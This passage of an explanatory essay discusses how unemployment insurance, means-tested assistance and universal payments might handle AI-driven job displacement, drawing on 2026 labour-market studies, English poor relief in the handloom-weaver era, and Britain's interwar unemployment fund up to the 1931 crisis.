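# Income protection for workers displaced by AI: what the history of social insurance shows

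## Three ways to replace a lost wage, and the shock AI could bring

Every rich country pays an income to at least some of the people who lose their jobs, through schemes such as unemployment insurance and jobseeker's allowance. Their designers mostly had recessions and failing firms in mind. Economists and AI companies now ask whether these schemes could cope if AI displaced many workers within a few years. Workers are displaced when they lose their jobs because nobody needs them to do the work any longer, not because they quit or did something wrong.

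There are three basic ways to replace a lost wage. Contributory insurance pays a benefit earned through earlier contributions from the worker, the employer or both, without a test of need. In the United States, employers pay a payroll tax into a state fund, and in most states a laid-off worker can draw part of the old wage for up to 26 weeks, regardless of household savings. Means-tested assistance goes only to people whose income and assets, or their household's, fall below a limit. Australia has no unemployment fund. Its JobSeeker Payment comes out of general taxation, has no time limit, and shrinks or stops for people with other income or substantial savings. A universal payment gives every resident or citizen the same sum, whether or not they work. Alaska sends one to nearly all its residents each year from a fund built from oil revenue.

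Most countries combine these. A German who loses a steady job first draws an insurance benefit based on their old wage. If that benefit runs out before they find a new job (called exhaustion), means-tested assistance replaces it. The family keeps receiving the same child benefit as other families throughout.

Insurance protects people with a long work record but does little for anyone without one. Assistance requires no work record, but it excludes laid-off workers who have savings or a partner who still earns. A universal payment reaches everyone, but each person receives less. A budget that would give a tenth of the labour force half the average wage would give everyone in the labour force 5% of the average wage.

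To judge how a scheme handled a wave of job loss, we therefore need to know whether it lasted or legislators cut it back as costs rose, and whom it left out. We also need to know who paid when claims rose, which could be workers still in jobs, their employers, taxpayers, or the unemployed themselves through lower benefits. These answers have to be considered together because a scheme that leaves many people out costs less and may survive longer as a result, so survival alone is a poor measure of success.

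### What an insurance fund has to collect

Take a labour force of L people, a share u of whom are unemployed, and let the average wage be w. Let the benefit be a fraction r of that wage (the replacement rate), and let a fraction q of the unemployed actually draw it (the recipiency rate). The fund then pays out r × w × q × u × L. The people still in work number (1 − u) × L and earn w × (1 − u) × L between them. If the fund collects a share c of that payroll, its income equals its benefits when

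c = r × q × u / (1 − u)

since w and L cancel. This c is the break-even contribution rate. With a benefit of half the wage (r = 0.5) that every unemployed person draws (q = 1), it is 2.6% of payroll at 5% unemployment, 5.6% at 10% and 12.5% at 20%. The rate rises faster than unemployment does, because each person who moves from work to benefit adds to the claims and also stops contributing. Contributions around the world usually lie between 1% and 3% of gross earnings, so only the lowest of those figures is within the range that workers and employers are used to.

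The formula is crude because it assumes that the unemployed used to earn the average wage, that the fund can collect contributions on the whole payroll, and that wages don't fall, which AI might well cause them to do. It does show how much a fund saves by excluding people. If only three in ten of the unemployed draw benefits, the break-even rate at 10% unemployment drops from 5.6% to 1.7%.

A fund can cover a short slump with money saved in better years. Suppose unemployment repeatedly runs at 5% for eight years and then 10% for two. With the same half-wage benefit, a steady contribution of 3.2% of payroll covers the full ten years. The fund builds a reserve of about 4.5% of a year's payroll in the first eight years and spends it in the next two. If unemployment stays at 10% in the eleventh year, the fund has to raise contributions to 5.6%, cut benefits by more than two-fifths, or get money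 from taxpayers. If unemployment had risen to 20% after the first eight years, the reserve would have lasted about seven months.

Lasting job loss is therefore a different kind of problem for a fund, and a bigger reserve only postpones it. Insurance uses money from people and years with few losses to cover those with many. If a large part of the workforce loses its work for good, fewer people pay in and no good years follow to refill the fund. The scheme then becomes a transfer from people with jobs or capital to people who have lost their work, and it needs continuing political support.

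It also matters whether unemployment rises because more people lose their jobs or because they take longer to find new ones. If a share s of employed people lose their jobs each month and stay out of work for D months on average, u / (1 − u) settles at s × D, and the break-even rate becomes r × q × s × D. If 1% lose their jobs each month and take five months to find another, the break-even rate is 2.5% of payroll. If the search takes ten months, the rate rises to 5%, even with no increase in layoffs.

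### AI and jobs at the end of 2026

AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026. US unemployment fell from 4.5% (7.8 million people) in November 2025 to 4.0% (6.9 million) in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December. Among people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree, many of whom do the office work that AI does best, the rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

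The headline unemployment rate makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it is. Employment hardly changed over the year while the labour force shrank by about a million, so unemployment fell more because people left the labour force than because they found jobs (participation has moved little since January). Payrolls were flat in November, and 28.0% of the unemployed had been looking for work for 27 weeks or more, which is longer than most states pay benefits. None of this is necessarily related to AI, but it means that many people can run out of benefits even when the unemployment rate is low.

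Most of the worry concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far AI could do their tasks and compared employment with November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so they found no economy-wide displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

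The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and much less because they let more of them go. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment held steady or rose in occupations where people use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without making a causal claim. It narrows when they control for the education an occupation requires, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern.

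Other data point to the same channel. Since late 2022, US unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among young people. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that this is because job searches have become longer (D has risen), while workers in those occupations are not losing jobs any faster (s has not risen). In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Contract terminations have also declined, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

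AI seems to explain only part of the general slowdown in hiring. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) breaks down the fall between July 2023 and March 2026 in the rate at which Americans leave unemployment. The rate fell most among people with a strong attachment to work whose occupations are highly exposed to AI. They are a small share of the unemployed, however, and account for at most about a third of the total decline. Less-exposed workers account for roughly half. On these figures, a programme open only to people displaced by AI would miss most of those who now take longer to find work.

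Claims for unemployment insurance show the strain on the funds more directly. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, matched California's claims to measures of AI exposure and found no statewide surge through May 2026. Claims did rise and stay high among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in the technology sectors. More recently, by one of the tracker's two measures, the three-month average of new claims from highly exposed occupations fell from about 52,200 to 49,900 in the September update, and the California Policy Lab, which runs the tracker, reported another modest fall in October. But new claims measure job losses, so they would barely reflect a shock that works through slower hiring.

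Researchers disagree about whether young graduates are in particular trouble. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. Unemployment among them did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had not been searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

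This is serious evidence against a sudden collapse, but it contradicts the payroll findings less than it seems to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the household survey but doesn't appear in the exposed occupation in the payroll data. The survey also includes few people from such a narrow group, so it could miss a moderate effect.

Timing poses a harder challenge. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and accepts that AI may be part of the reason. It also cites two papers which find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022 but before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for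 rival explanations, the decline among entry-level workers did not become notable until 2024, when the models were much better and more firms used them. More broadly, SIEPR finds that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. This is hard to reconcile with Kaymak's result, and suggests that findings depend heavily on how researchers rank occupations and which workers they compare.

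On balance, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody yet knows exactly by how much. Its effect on total unemployment has probably been small.

### A temporary shock or a lasting one

These data cannot show which kind of shock would follow if the effect grew. In an economic policy framework that ties its proposals to the level of unemployment, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles again, from an enduring restructuring, in which demand for human labour stays much lower. The company has an interest in how governments respond, but the distinction is sound. Temporary support suits a temporary shock because it can end when hiring recovers, but after a lasting fall in demand it would run out while recipients were still unemployed. Anthropic adds that some measures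 that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by tying income more closely to having a job.

Temporary and lasting shocks look much alike at the start. Unemployment rises, people take longer to find work, and it may take years to learn whether the old jobs or comparable new ones are coming back. A government that treats a lasting shock as temporary drains its fund, while mistaking a recession for a lasting shock leaves it with a permanent programme for a temporary problem.

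Economic models don't resolve the matter either. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes an economy that can settle in any of three states. In one, nobody uses AI. In another, AI keeps improving without limit, with little loss of employment. In the middle case, with some AI, productivity more than triples and employment falls by 23% in the long run, with half of that fall in the first five years. If unemployment starts at 4% and everyone who loses work keeps looking for it, the middle case would raise unemployment to about 15% after five years and 26% in the long run. A fund paying half the average wage to everyone unemployed would need 8.9% of payroll after five years and 17.6% in the long run. These figures illustrate one of several possible outcomes, and the model's results are sensitive to its parameters.

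Past technologies also destroyed occupations, yet total employment grew, which is the best reason to expect the same with AI. AI could be different partly because it may displace workers faster. An insurance fund with twenty years to adjust can raise contributions in small steps, but three years is too short for that. So far, firms have adopted AI quickly but with little effect on employment. SIEPR reports that in the Census Bureau's survey, about 20% of firms use AI and only 5% see any effect on their headcount, with as many gains as losses.

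AI may also affect many occupations at once. When a single trade declines, its workers can move into related ones while contributions from the rest of the economy support them. If bookkeepers, translators, junior programmers and customer-service staff all need new work in the same few years, there will be fewer related jobs to move into. Their searches will take longer, and those who retrain will have to guess which occupations will be safe by the time they finish.

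Workers displaced by AI may have been better paid than the usual claimant. If they had earned one and a half times the average wage of those still employed, a fund that replaced half their pay at 10% unemployment would need 8.3% of payroll instead of 5.6%. A ceiling on benefits avoids this increase by shifting the loss to the claimant. A maximum of half the average wage would replace only a third of such a worker's former pay, while their mortgage payments would stay the same. California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* is studying whether workers in exposed occupations claim more often than others and for longer, but its results are not yet available.

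The evidence so far is most worrying for people who never get a first job. Fairlie and Wu point out that firms can respond to a new technology by hiring fewer beginners well before they dismiss anyone, and the American and French data show reduced hiring. A graduate who has never worked has paid no contributions and has no former wage to replace, so ordinary unemployment insurance gives that person nothing. Means-tested assistance can help, unless the graduate lives with parents whose income counts against the claim. In the formula, such people raise u and lower q, so their unemployment adds nothing to the benefits the fund pays out. An insurance fund could therefore stay solvent for several years while a growing share of the unemployed had no right to draw on it.

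## English poor relief and the first machines, 1795–1848

England had means-tested assistance long before machines took over spinning, weaving and threshing. An Act of 1601 required each parish (the smallest unit of local government, often a single village) to support those of its people who could not support themselves, and to tax local property to pay for it. Historians call this system the Old Poor Law because Parliament replaced much of it in 1834. It was generous for its time. England spent 7.5 times as much per head as France in the 1780s, according to *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (Greif and Iyigun, 2012). The economic historian George Boyer estimates that spending peaked at 2.7% of GDP in 1818–20.

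### How a parish supported its poor

Overseers in each parish collected the tax, known as the poor rate, and had wide discretion over whom to help. They might pay a widow a weekly pension, find work for an able-bodied man or turn him away as undeserving. From 1697 people on relief had to wear the letter P and their parish's initials. London Lives' *The Poor Law and Charity* explains that neighbours could give alms to people wearing the badge knowing that the overseers had vetted them. Parents, children and grandparents also had a legal duty to support one another, an idea that returned in the household means test of 1931.

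Each person could claim relief from only one parish, usually through birth, marriage or apprenticeship. An Act of 1662 let parishes send away newcomers who seemed likely to need relief, but from 1795 they could remove only those who applied for it. Adam Smith thought these settlement rules kept workers from moving to where the jobs were. Boyer finds that parishes used them selectively, against single women, older workers and men with large families. Many parishes also helped outsiders, who in 1803 made up more than 16% of the people on relief outside London.

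In May 1795, when bread was expensive, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire adopted a scale that guaranteed every household a minimum weekly income based on the price of bread and the size of the family. If the guarantee was 12 shillings and a man earned 9, the parish paid him the other 3. If he earned a shilling more, he lost a shilling of relief, and if his employer cut his wage by a shilling, the parish made up the loss. Such scales therefore gave workers less reason to earn more and employers less reason to pay more. Most of them lasted only while food was expensive. Parishes more commonly paid allowances to large families and winter relief to unemployed farm labourers.

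Employers learned to use poor relief to lower their own labour costs. Large farmers dominated parish meetings because votes depended on property. In grain districts they could lay men off in winter, leave the parish to support them, and hire them again for the harvest. Shopkeepers and family farmers who employed nobody helped pay for this relief. Boyer concludes in *Politics and Welfare* that part of the rise in relief spending was a subsidy to farmers. According to The Victorian Web, some landowners demolished empty cottages and hired labourers from neighbouring parishes, so those parishes had to support the labourers when the work ended.

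### The handloom weavers

The first wave of textile machinery did less lasting damage to employment than the second. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. But the cheap yarn had to be woven, and weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) estimates that the number of weavers peaked at close to 250,000 around 1810–20. In their best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer.

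Handloom weavers' high pay made it worthwhile to replace them with machines. The first commercial power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, averaged about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good handloom weaver. It could still compete because women operated it for lower wages and longer hours. Another new machine prepared the thread, so one weaver with an assistant could run two looms. Allen calculates that if handloom weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, the power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing, a speed it did not reach until around 1820.

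Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. Power looms can't have caused all of this fall, since few firms had them yet. War and the many newcomers to a trade that was easy to enter probably caused much of the early decline. Power looms then sped up, reaching 100 passes of the shuttle a minute by 1836 and 130 by 1842. Handloom weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, and their numbers fell soon afterwards. By mid-century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a handloom weaver.

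Weavers' pay fell before their jobs went, so during the worst of the fall many were still working for less money and were not unemployed in the usual sense. A modern unemployment fund would have paid them nothing until they gave up weaving, and would then have based their benefit on a very low wage.

The weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage. In 1808 George Rose introduced a bill for them with their employers' consent, though he told the Commons that he was not convinced of the principle himself, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Hansard also records that a year later Davies Giddy opposed a petition from Lancashire weavers as soon as it arrived, and called fixing wages by law "the most ruinous principle" a country could adopt. The Commons had given a minimum wage bill a much friendlier hearing in 1795, according to *The Industrial Revolution*.

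Weavers kept petitioning Parliament. Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c* records that a committee considered several petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Paisley in 1811. In 1827 more than ten thousand Norwich weavers asked for legally fixed wages, and some employers made the same request, according to Hansard's *Regulation of Wages*. Employers may have joined in because one who raised pay alone would have lost business to those who didn't. Parliament never granted the weavers a minimum wage.

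Poor relief was the weavers' remaining source of support. County totals don't show how much of it went to them, but Lancashire, where many of them lived, spent only 4.4 shillings per head in 1831, compared with 10.1 in England and Wales and 19.3 in rural Sussex. Between 1812 and 1831, Lancashire's spending per head fell by 40%, about twice the national fall. Prices also fell, so the real cut was smaller. Lancashire also needed relief less than Sussex in some ways, because its mills employed women and children and northern farm wages had risen. Even so, these figures show no sign that relief grew to meet the weavers' losses.

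### Why a parish could not insure its own trade

Suppose the property in a weaving village has a rental value of £1,000 a year, and 20 families each need £10 of relief. The parish has to collect 20% of the rental value. If the trade collapses, 60 families may need help, while the rental value falls to £750. The parish then has to collect 80%. Shopkeepers who have lost their customers cannot pay that, and some will need relief themselves.

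If ten such villages shared the cost and only one lost its trade, each could manage with a rate of about 25%. But ten weaving villages could all lose their trade at once, so the pool has to include places and industries that are unharmed by the machines or profit from them. Under the Old Poor Law, a mill owner in Stockport paid poor rates in Stockport and owed nothing to a weaving village in another parish, even if his looms had taken its work.

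Southall, in *Neither State nor Market*, argues that parish finance suited farming districts, where landowners needed to keep labourers nearby for the harvest. In industrial towns, many property owners had much less reason to keep workers nearby. People also moved too often for the settlement rules to work, and overseers found it harder to judge who deserved help.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

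Threshing machines caused unrest on farms in southern and eastern England. Labourers had earned up to half of their winter income by beating grain from the husk by hand. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. From August 1830, farm workers and local craftsmen burned barns, broke machines and sent threatening letters in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". The army restored order after more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

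Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located machines using agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830, then compared these locations with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one. After controlling for population, occupations and location, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 additional riots, more than the average parish had.

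This could still mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, something that affects whether farmers bought machines but should affect riots only through the machines. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, though they had not been noticeably calmer before. By this method, each extra machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

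The direction of the effect is convincing, but the estimate of its size is not. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers, only 36 had advertised one, so most machines are missing from the data. Using soil as the instrument assigns its whole effect on riots to the few machines on record. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the true effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine. Wheat farming also brought more winter layoffs, which could have caused riots without any machines. Caprettini and Voth had too little data to control fully for anger at the Poor Law. Their account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), describes rioters driving out overseers of the poor.

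The link between machines and riots seems to have been weaker where workers could find other work. It was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the more distant half. It was also weaker where less common land had passed into private hands. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on these smaller groups. An earlier version of their 2020 article, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the spread of technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had rioted. The 2020 article does not repeat that claim, so the earlier finding is weak evidence that unrest held back the machines.

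### Whether relief kept the peace

Some people at the time saw relief as a way to make machinery acceptable. Sir Frederick Eden, who surveyed the English poor in 1797, argued that machines enriched the country while throwing industrious people out of work, and that relief should ease the hardship without stopping the machines. *Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) develops this idea into a theory of why England industrialised first. In this theory, if relief is reliable, an inventor who fails will not starve, and workers who lose their trade have less reason to turn violent.

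To test it, they compared relief in 39 counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots in the years that followed. In their main estimate, a county that raised about six shillings more per head (one standard deviation) had roughly 53% fewer food riots than average. This result is fragile, because it loses statistical significance once they allow for changes over time that affected the whole country. It becomes significant again, though not with every method, if they leave out 1816–30, when counties with more relief had more riots. Some of the margins of error are also unreliable because they rest on grouping the counties into only three regions. For most dates, they measure relief by all local tax revenue, only part of which went to the poor.

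A second paper by Greif and Iyigun, *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (2013), concludes that relief calmed food riots until about 1800, after which the effect faded. Protests over land and enclosure rose with relief throughout. Perhaps relief linked to the price of bread could prevent riots about bread but did little for people who had lost their land or their work. The Swing riots fit this reading, since they were frequent in Berkshire and Sussex, where relief per head was well above the national average. But relief was high there partly because so many people were poor, so this doesn't show that it failed, and there might have been more violence without it.

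The evidence on innovation is even weaker. Counties with more relief had more patents in several of Greif and Iyigun's estimates. But earlier food riots had no significant effect on patents, so the data don't support the claim that relief helped inventors by preventing riots. Among 17 European states, those with better relief systems won more recognition for their inventions at the international exhibitions of 1851 and 1876, but they also differed in many other ways.

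### The reform of 1834

The government appointed a royal commission on poor relief in 1832, after the Swing riots. Relief costs were high, and the economist Thomas Malthus's attacks on relief were widely influential. The commission's report blamed much of the trouble on relief itself, for making labourers idle and improvident. It proposed grouping parishes into larger unions and ending relief for able-bodied people in their own homes. They would instead have to enter a workhouse, which would be unpleasant enough to deter anyone with another way to live. Under this "workhouse test", officials would no longer need to judge who was deserving, because only the desperate would apply.

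The workhouse test suited handloom weavers poorly. A weaver needed a supplement to his shrinking wage, but he could get help only by giving up his loom and his home. Grouping parishes into larger unions did not solve the financing problem either, because each parish still paid for most of its own poor until 1865.

Parliament adopted much of the plan in 1834. Real spending per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841. In the industrial north, however, officials' attempts to set up unions in 1837 met strong opposition, and an 1842 order allowed relief outside the workhouse in return for work where officials could not enforce the workhouse test. In 1841 only about 15% of people on relief were in workhouses. Historians disagree about how many able-bodied men still received help at home, but the system as a whole clearly became much less generous.

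The commission's case rested on its account of cause and effect, which the economist Mark Blaug challenged in the 1960s after re-examining the answers that parishes had sent it. He argued that low wages and a shortage of farm work had led parishes to pay relief, not the other way round, and that by 1832 most parishes had stopped topping up the wages of men in work. Boyer's evidence on timing supports him. Farm labourers' real wages in the grain counties of the south fell by about 19% between 1767–70 and 1795, before the Speenhamland scale could have had any effect. Women and children were also losing cottage work such as spinning.

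Some evidence contradicts the revisionists. Boyer's study of parishes in 1826–30 found that child allowances raised birth rates, as Malthus had claimed. Farmers also responded to relief by laying men off in winter. Relief clearly changed people's behaviour, but the best evidence of abuse concerns employers, and the workhouse test punished the people they laid off.

Some skilled workers had begun to insure themselves. From 1798 a society of London tinplate workers paid members eight shillings a week while they were out of work through no fault of their own, and required them to report to a steward every day. Other unions paid unemployed members to walk from town to town to look for work. That helped when trade was bad in one place, but the slump of 1848, possibly the first to hit the whole country severely at once, left them no better place to look. Southall describes how a few unions built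 much larger funds over the next two decades. Members typically paid a shilling a week, about 3% of a skilled engineer's wage but a tenth of an unskilled labourer's.

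## Britain's unemployment insurance, 1911–1935

In 1911 Parliament created the first compulsory national scheme of unemployment insurance. Its designers copied the funds that skilled workers' unions had built over the previous century, but they made everyone in the chosen trades join. If membership had been optional, mainly people who expected to lose their jobs would have joined. Over the next 25 years the scheme grew to cover nearly 12 million people and borrowed £115 million. It also survived the breakup of a government over whether to cut unemployment benefits.

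### A fund for temporary unemployment

The 1911 Act covered about 2.25 million workers, nearly all of them men, in building, shipbuilding, engineering and a few other trades. Unemployment in these trades was due "not to a permanent contraction but to a temporary oscillation" in business, according to a later royal commission quoted in Merriam and Bochner's *The Roles of Unemployment Insurance and Unemployment Assistance in Great Britain*.

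The worker and the employer each paid 2½ pence a week, and the state added a third of their combined payment. After a six-day wait, a worker who lost his job could draw 7 shillings a week, whatever his old wage had been. (Twelve pence made a shilling, and 20 shillings made a pound.) He earned one week of benefit for every five weekly contributions, up to 15 weeks a year. He got nothing if he had quit, been fired for misconduct or gone on strike.

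Under the Old Poor Law, overseers had judged who deserved help. Unemployment insurance instead based entitlement on a worker's record of contributions, which Winston Churchill called the "morality of mathematics". The historian Noel Whiteside quotes the phrase in an essay for Diaz-Bone, Didry and Salais (2015), *Law and Conventions from a Historical Perspective*.

The scheme was financed cautiously. Each member brought in about 6.7 pence a week and each claimant cost 84 pence, so the fund could have paid every unemployed member until unemployment reached about 7.4%, ignoring administrative costs. It could withstand a slightly higher rate because the waiting period and the 15-week limit left some of the unemployed without benefit. The government's actuary had planned for unemployment of 8.6%. The actual rate in the insured trades was about 4% before the First World War and under 1% by its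 end, as the Minister of Labour, Sir Robert Horne, told the Commons (Hansard, 1920).

### Twelve million members and an immediate slump

When the war ended, the government supported demobilised soldiers and munitions workers through a tax-funded "out-of-work donation" rather than insurance. It paid 29 shillings a week at first and required no contributions. Whiteside explains that ministers could not send men who had fought for their country to the Poor Law. Horne thought the donation discouraged work and tempted employers to put people on short time at the taxpayer's expense, so he insisted that its permanent replacement be contributory.

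The Unemployment Insurance Act of 1920 brought in most other manual workers and raised benefits to 15 shillings a week for men and 12 for women. It left out farm workers, domestic servants, office workers earning more than £250 a year, and many public employees with secure jobs. Horne said farm workers and servants were left out because they were seldom unemployed and would resent paying. W. R. Smith, an MP connected with a farm workers' organisation, disputed this in July, saying that large numbers of farm workers in some areas had already lost their jobs and that many wanted to join (Hansard, 1920). The government refused, and farm workers had to wait until 1936.

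If Horne was right about the risk, excluding these workers also deprived the fund of some of its safest contributors. The 1920 Act created a similar danger by letting whole industries set up their own schemes, because industries with a low risk of unemployment had the most to gain from leaving. Only banking and insurance left before Parliament suspended the option in 1921.

The slump began in the winter of 1920–21, before most new members had paid much in. A much smaller membership had built up the fund's reserve, which stood at £23.75 million at the end of 1920, according to Hansard's *Unemployment Insurance Fund*. That was about £2 per member, or less than three weeks of a man's benefit. The fund paid out £22 million in the next five months, and by mid-June only £7.25 million was left. It began to borrow in July.

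Between April 1919 and July 1922, contributions covered about two-thirds of what the fund spent. Employers paid in £26.1 million, workers £22.1 million and the state £14.7 million, according to Hansard (1922), while benefits alone cost £90.1 million. The old reserve and Treasury loans covered most of the shortfall.

### Benefits ahead of contributions

Most of the new members had not contributed long enough to qualify for benefit, and the only other public support was the Poor Law. Poor relief was still funded locally, so a town whose shipyard had closed would have struggled to pay for it, as the weaving parishes had. Ministers instead supported these workers from the insurance fund, and loosened its rules several times to do so.

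In March 1921 the government introduced "uncovenanted" benefit for members who had too few contributions or had used up their entitlement. It lasted up to 16 weeks in each of two eight-month periods, and Parliament soon allowed another six weeks. Officials at first treated the money as an advance and recorded it against the claimant's future contributions. Merriam and Bochner report that officials abandoned this practice as unrealistic as unemployment continued.

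Uncovenanted benefit was discretionary, so it brought back some of the judgments that the 1911 Act had tried to avoid. The minister could refuse it to single people living with relatives and to married women living with their husbands, on the grounds that they needed it less. Local committees' recommendations varied widely. The insurance scheme therefore had a form of household test ten years before the famous one of 1931.

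Labour's first government, in 1924, raised benefits and tried to turn the grant, by then called "extended" benefit, into a right. Claimants needed 30 contributions in the previous two years, but the minister could waive this condition. That November, just over half of men's claims were for extended benefit, compared with a third of women's, partly because married women found it hard to get.

The Conservative minister Sir Arthur Steel-Maitland tried to restore a single system in 1927. He compared it to fire insurance, where the payout for a burnt house is not tied to the premiums paid and is refused only if the owner started the fire (Hansard, 1927). Anyone with 30 contributions in the past two years would have a right to benefit with no fixed limit if he was "genuinely seeking work", a phrase Steel-Maitland admitted neither he nor his officials could define. Because contributions counted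 for only two years, a claimant could draw benefit for at most 74 weeks without a break.

Another MP, Mr Lunn, asked how miners whose pits had been closed for more than two years could have 30 contributions. Steel-Maitland put off answering. The 1927 Act covered such people with "transitional" benefit, which required only eight contributions in two years or 30 at any time. It was supposed to last a year, but Parliament kept renewing it. The number receiving it rose from about 120,000 in January 1929 to 526,000 in October 1931.

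These changes did keep the unemployed off the Poor Law. In 1931 there were nearly two million authorised claims for unemployment benefit, and only 59,000 people received poor relief because they were out of work (Luzardo-Luna and Paker, 2024, *Economic Relief in Recession*). But several hundred thousand people no longer needed much of a contribution record to qualify for the benefit, so contributors and taxpayers were paying for assistance that was still called insurance.

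### How the debt grew

The table shows the fund's debt at the end of each financial year, from Hansard (1933), and the unemployment rate among insured workers, from Eichengreen (1988), in *Unemployment in Interwar Britain*.

| Financial year (to March) | Debt at end of year (£ million) | Unemployment in the calendar year when it began |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | 14.0 | 17.0% |
| 1922–23 | 16.8 | 14.3% |
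| 1923–24 | 10.5 | 11.7% |
| 1924–25 | 7.4 | 10.3% |
| 1925–26 | 7.2 | 11.3% |
| 1926–27 | 24.7 | 12.5% |
| 1927–28 | 24.5 | 9.7% |
| 1928–29 | 36.0 | 10.8% |
| 1929–30 | 39.0 | 10.4% |
| 1930–31 | 75.4 | 16.1% |
| 1931–32 | 115.0 | 21.3% |
| 1932–33 | 115.0 | 22.1% |

The fund repaid more than half its debt between 1923 and 1926, while unemployment was above 10%. Its debt began to grow again in 1926, the year of the General Strike and a long stoppage in the coal mines. By early 1929, before the Depression began, the debt was five times what it had been three years earlier.

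Much of this unemployment was displacement. Before the war, coal, shipbuilding, cotton, engineering, and iron and steel had employed a quarter of British workers. Foreign competitors expanded during the war, and employment in these industries fell by more than a million between 1920 and 1925. In July 1929, these industries still accounted for nearly half of the insured unemployed. The scheme's founders had chosen trades with temporary slumps, but some of those trades were now shrinking permanently.

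Ministers watched the fund's "balancing point", the number of registered unemployed at which its income equalled its spending. In February 1922 it was about 1.25 million, according to Hansard (1922). By June 1929 it had fallen to a million, while 1.13 million people were on the register. The incoming Labour minister, Margaret Bondfield, blamed the Conservatives for reducing the fund's revenue by £10 million a year. The Spectator's *Unemployment Insurance* (1929) reported that she raised the state's contribution from two-fifths to half of what workers and employers paid together, as a stopgap to save the fund from bankruptcy. In 1930 she also made the Treasury pay the whole cost of transitional benefit. The balancing point rose to 1.24 million, but more than 1.5 million people were already on the register.

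Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1930) records how Bondfield weighed her options that March. Lower benefits would push people onto local poor relief, which could not bear the cost. Higher contributions would burden industry in a slump. The Treasury had almost doubled its payments and would refuse to give more. She therefore asked to borrow, though four months earlier she had criticised the Conservatives for doing so. She expected unemployment to fall soon, but the number of registered unemployed reached 2.5 million in May 1931.

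By June 1931 the fund was due to receive £44.6 million a year and pay out £84 million, excluding transitional benefit, according to Hansard (1931). To close the gap, contributions would have had to nearly double, to roughly 6% of the average man's wage. Parliament had first allowed the fund to borrow in 1921, up to £10 million. Bondfield now asked Parliament to raise the limit to £115 million.

### The crisis of 1931

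A royal commission had just proposed to cut weekly benefits by 2 shillings, raise contributions and limit insurance benefit to 26 weeks. Bondfield refused to act on these proposals before the commission's final report. But the government passed an Anomalies Act, which made it harder for married women and seasonal workers to claim. This was the least politically risky cut, since it fell on people with little influence over the unions or Parliament.

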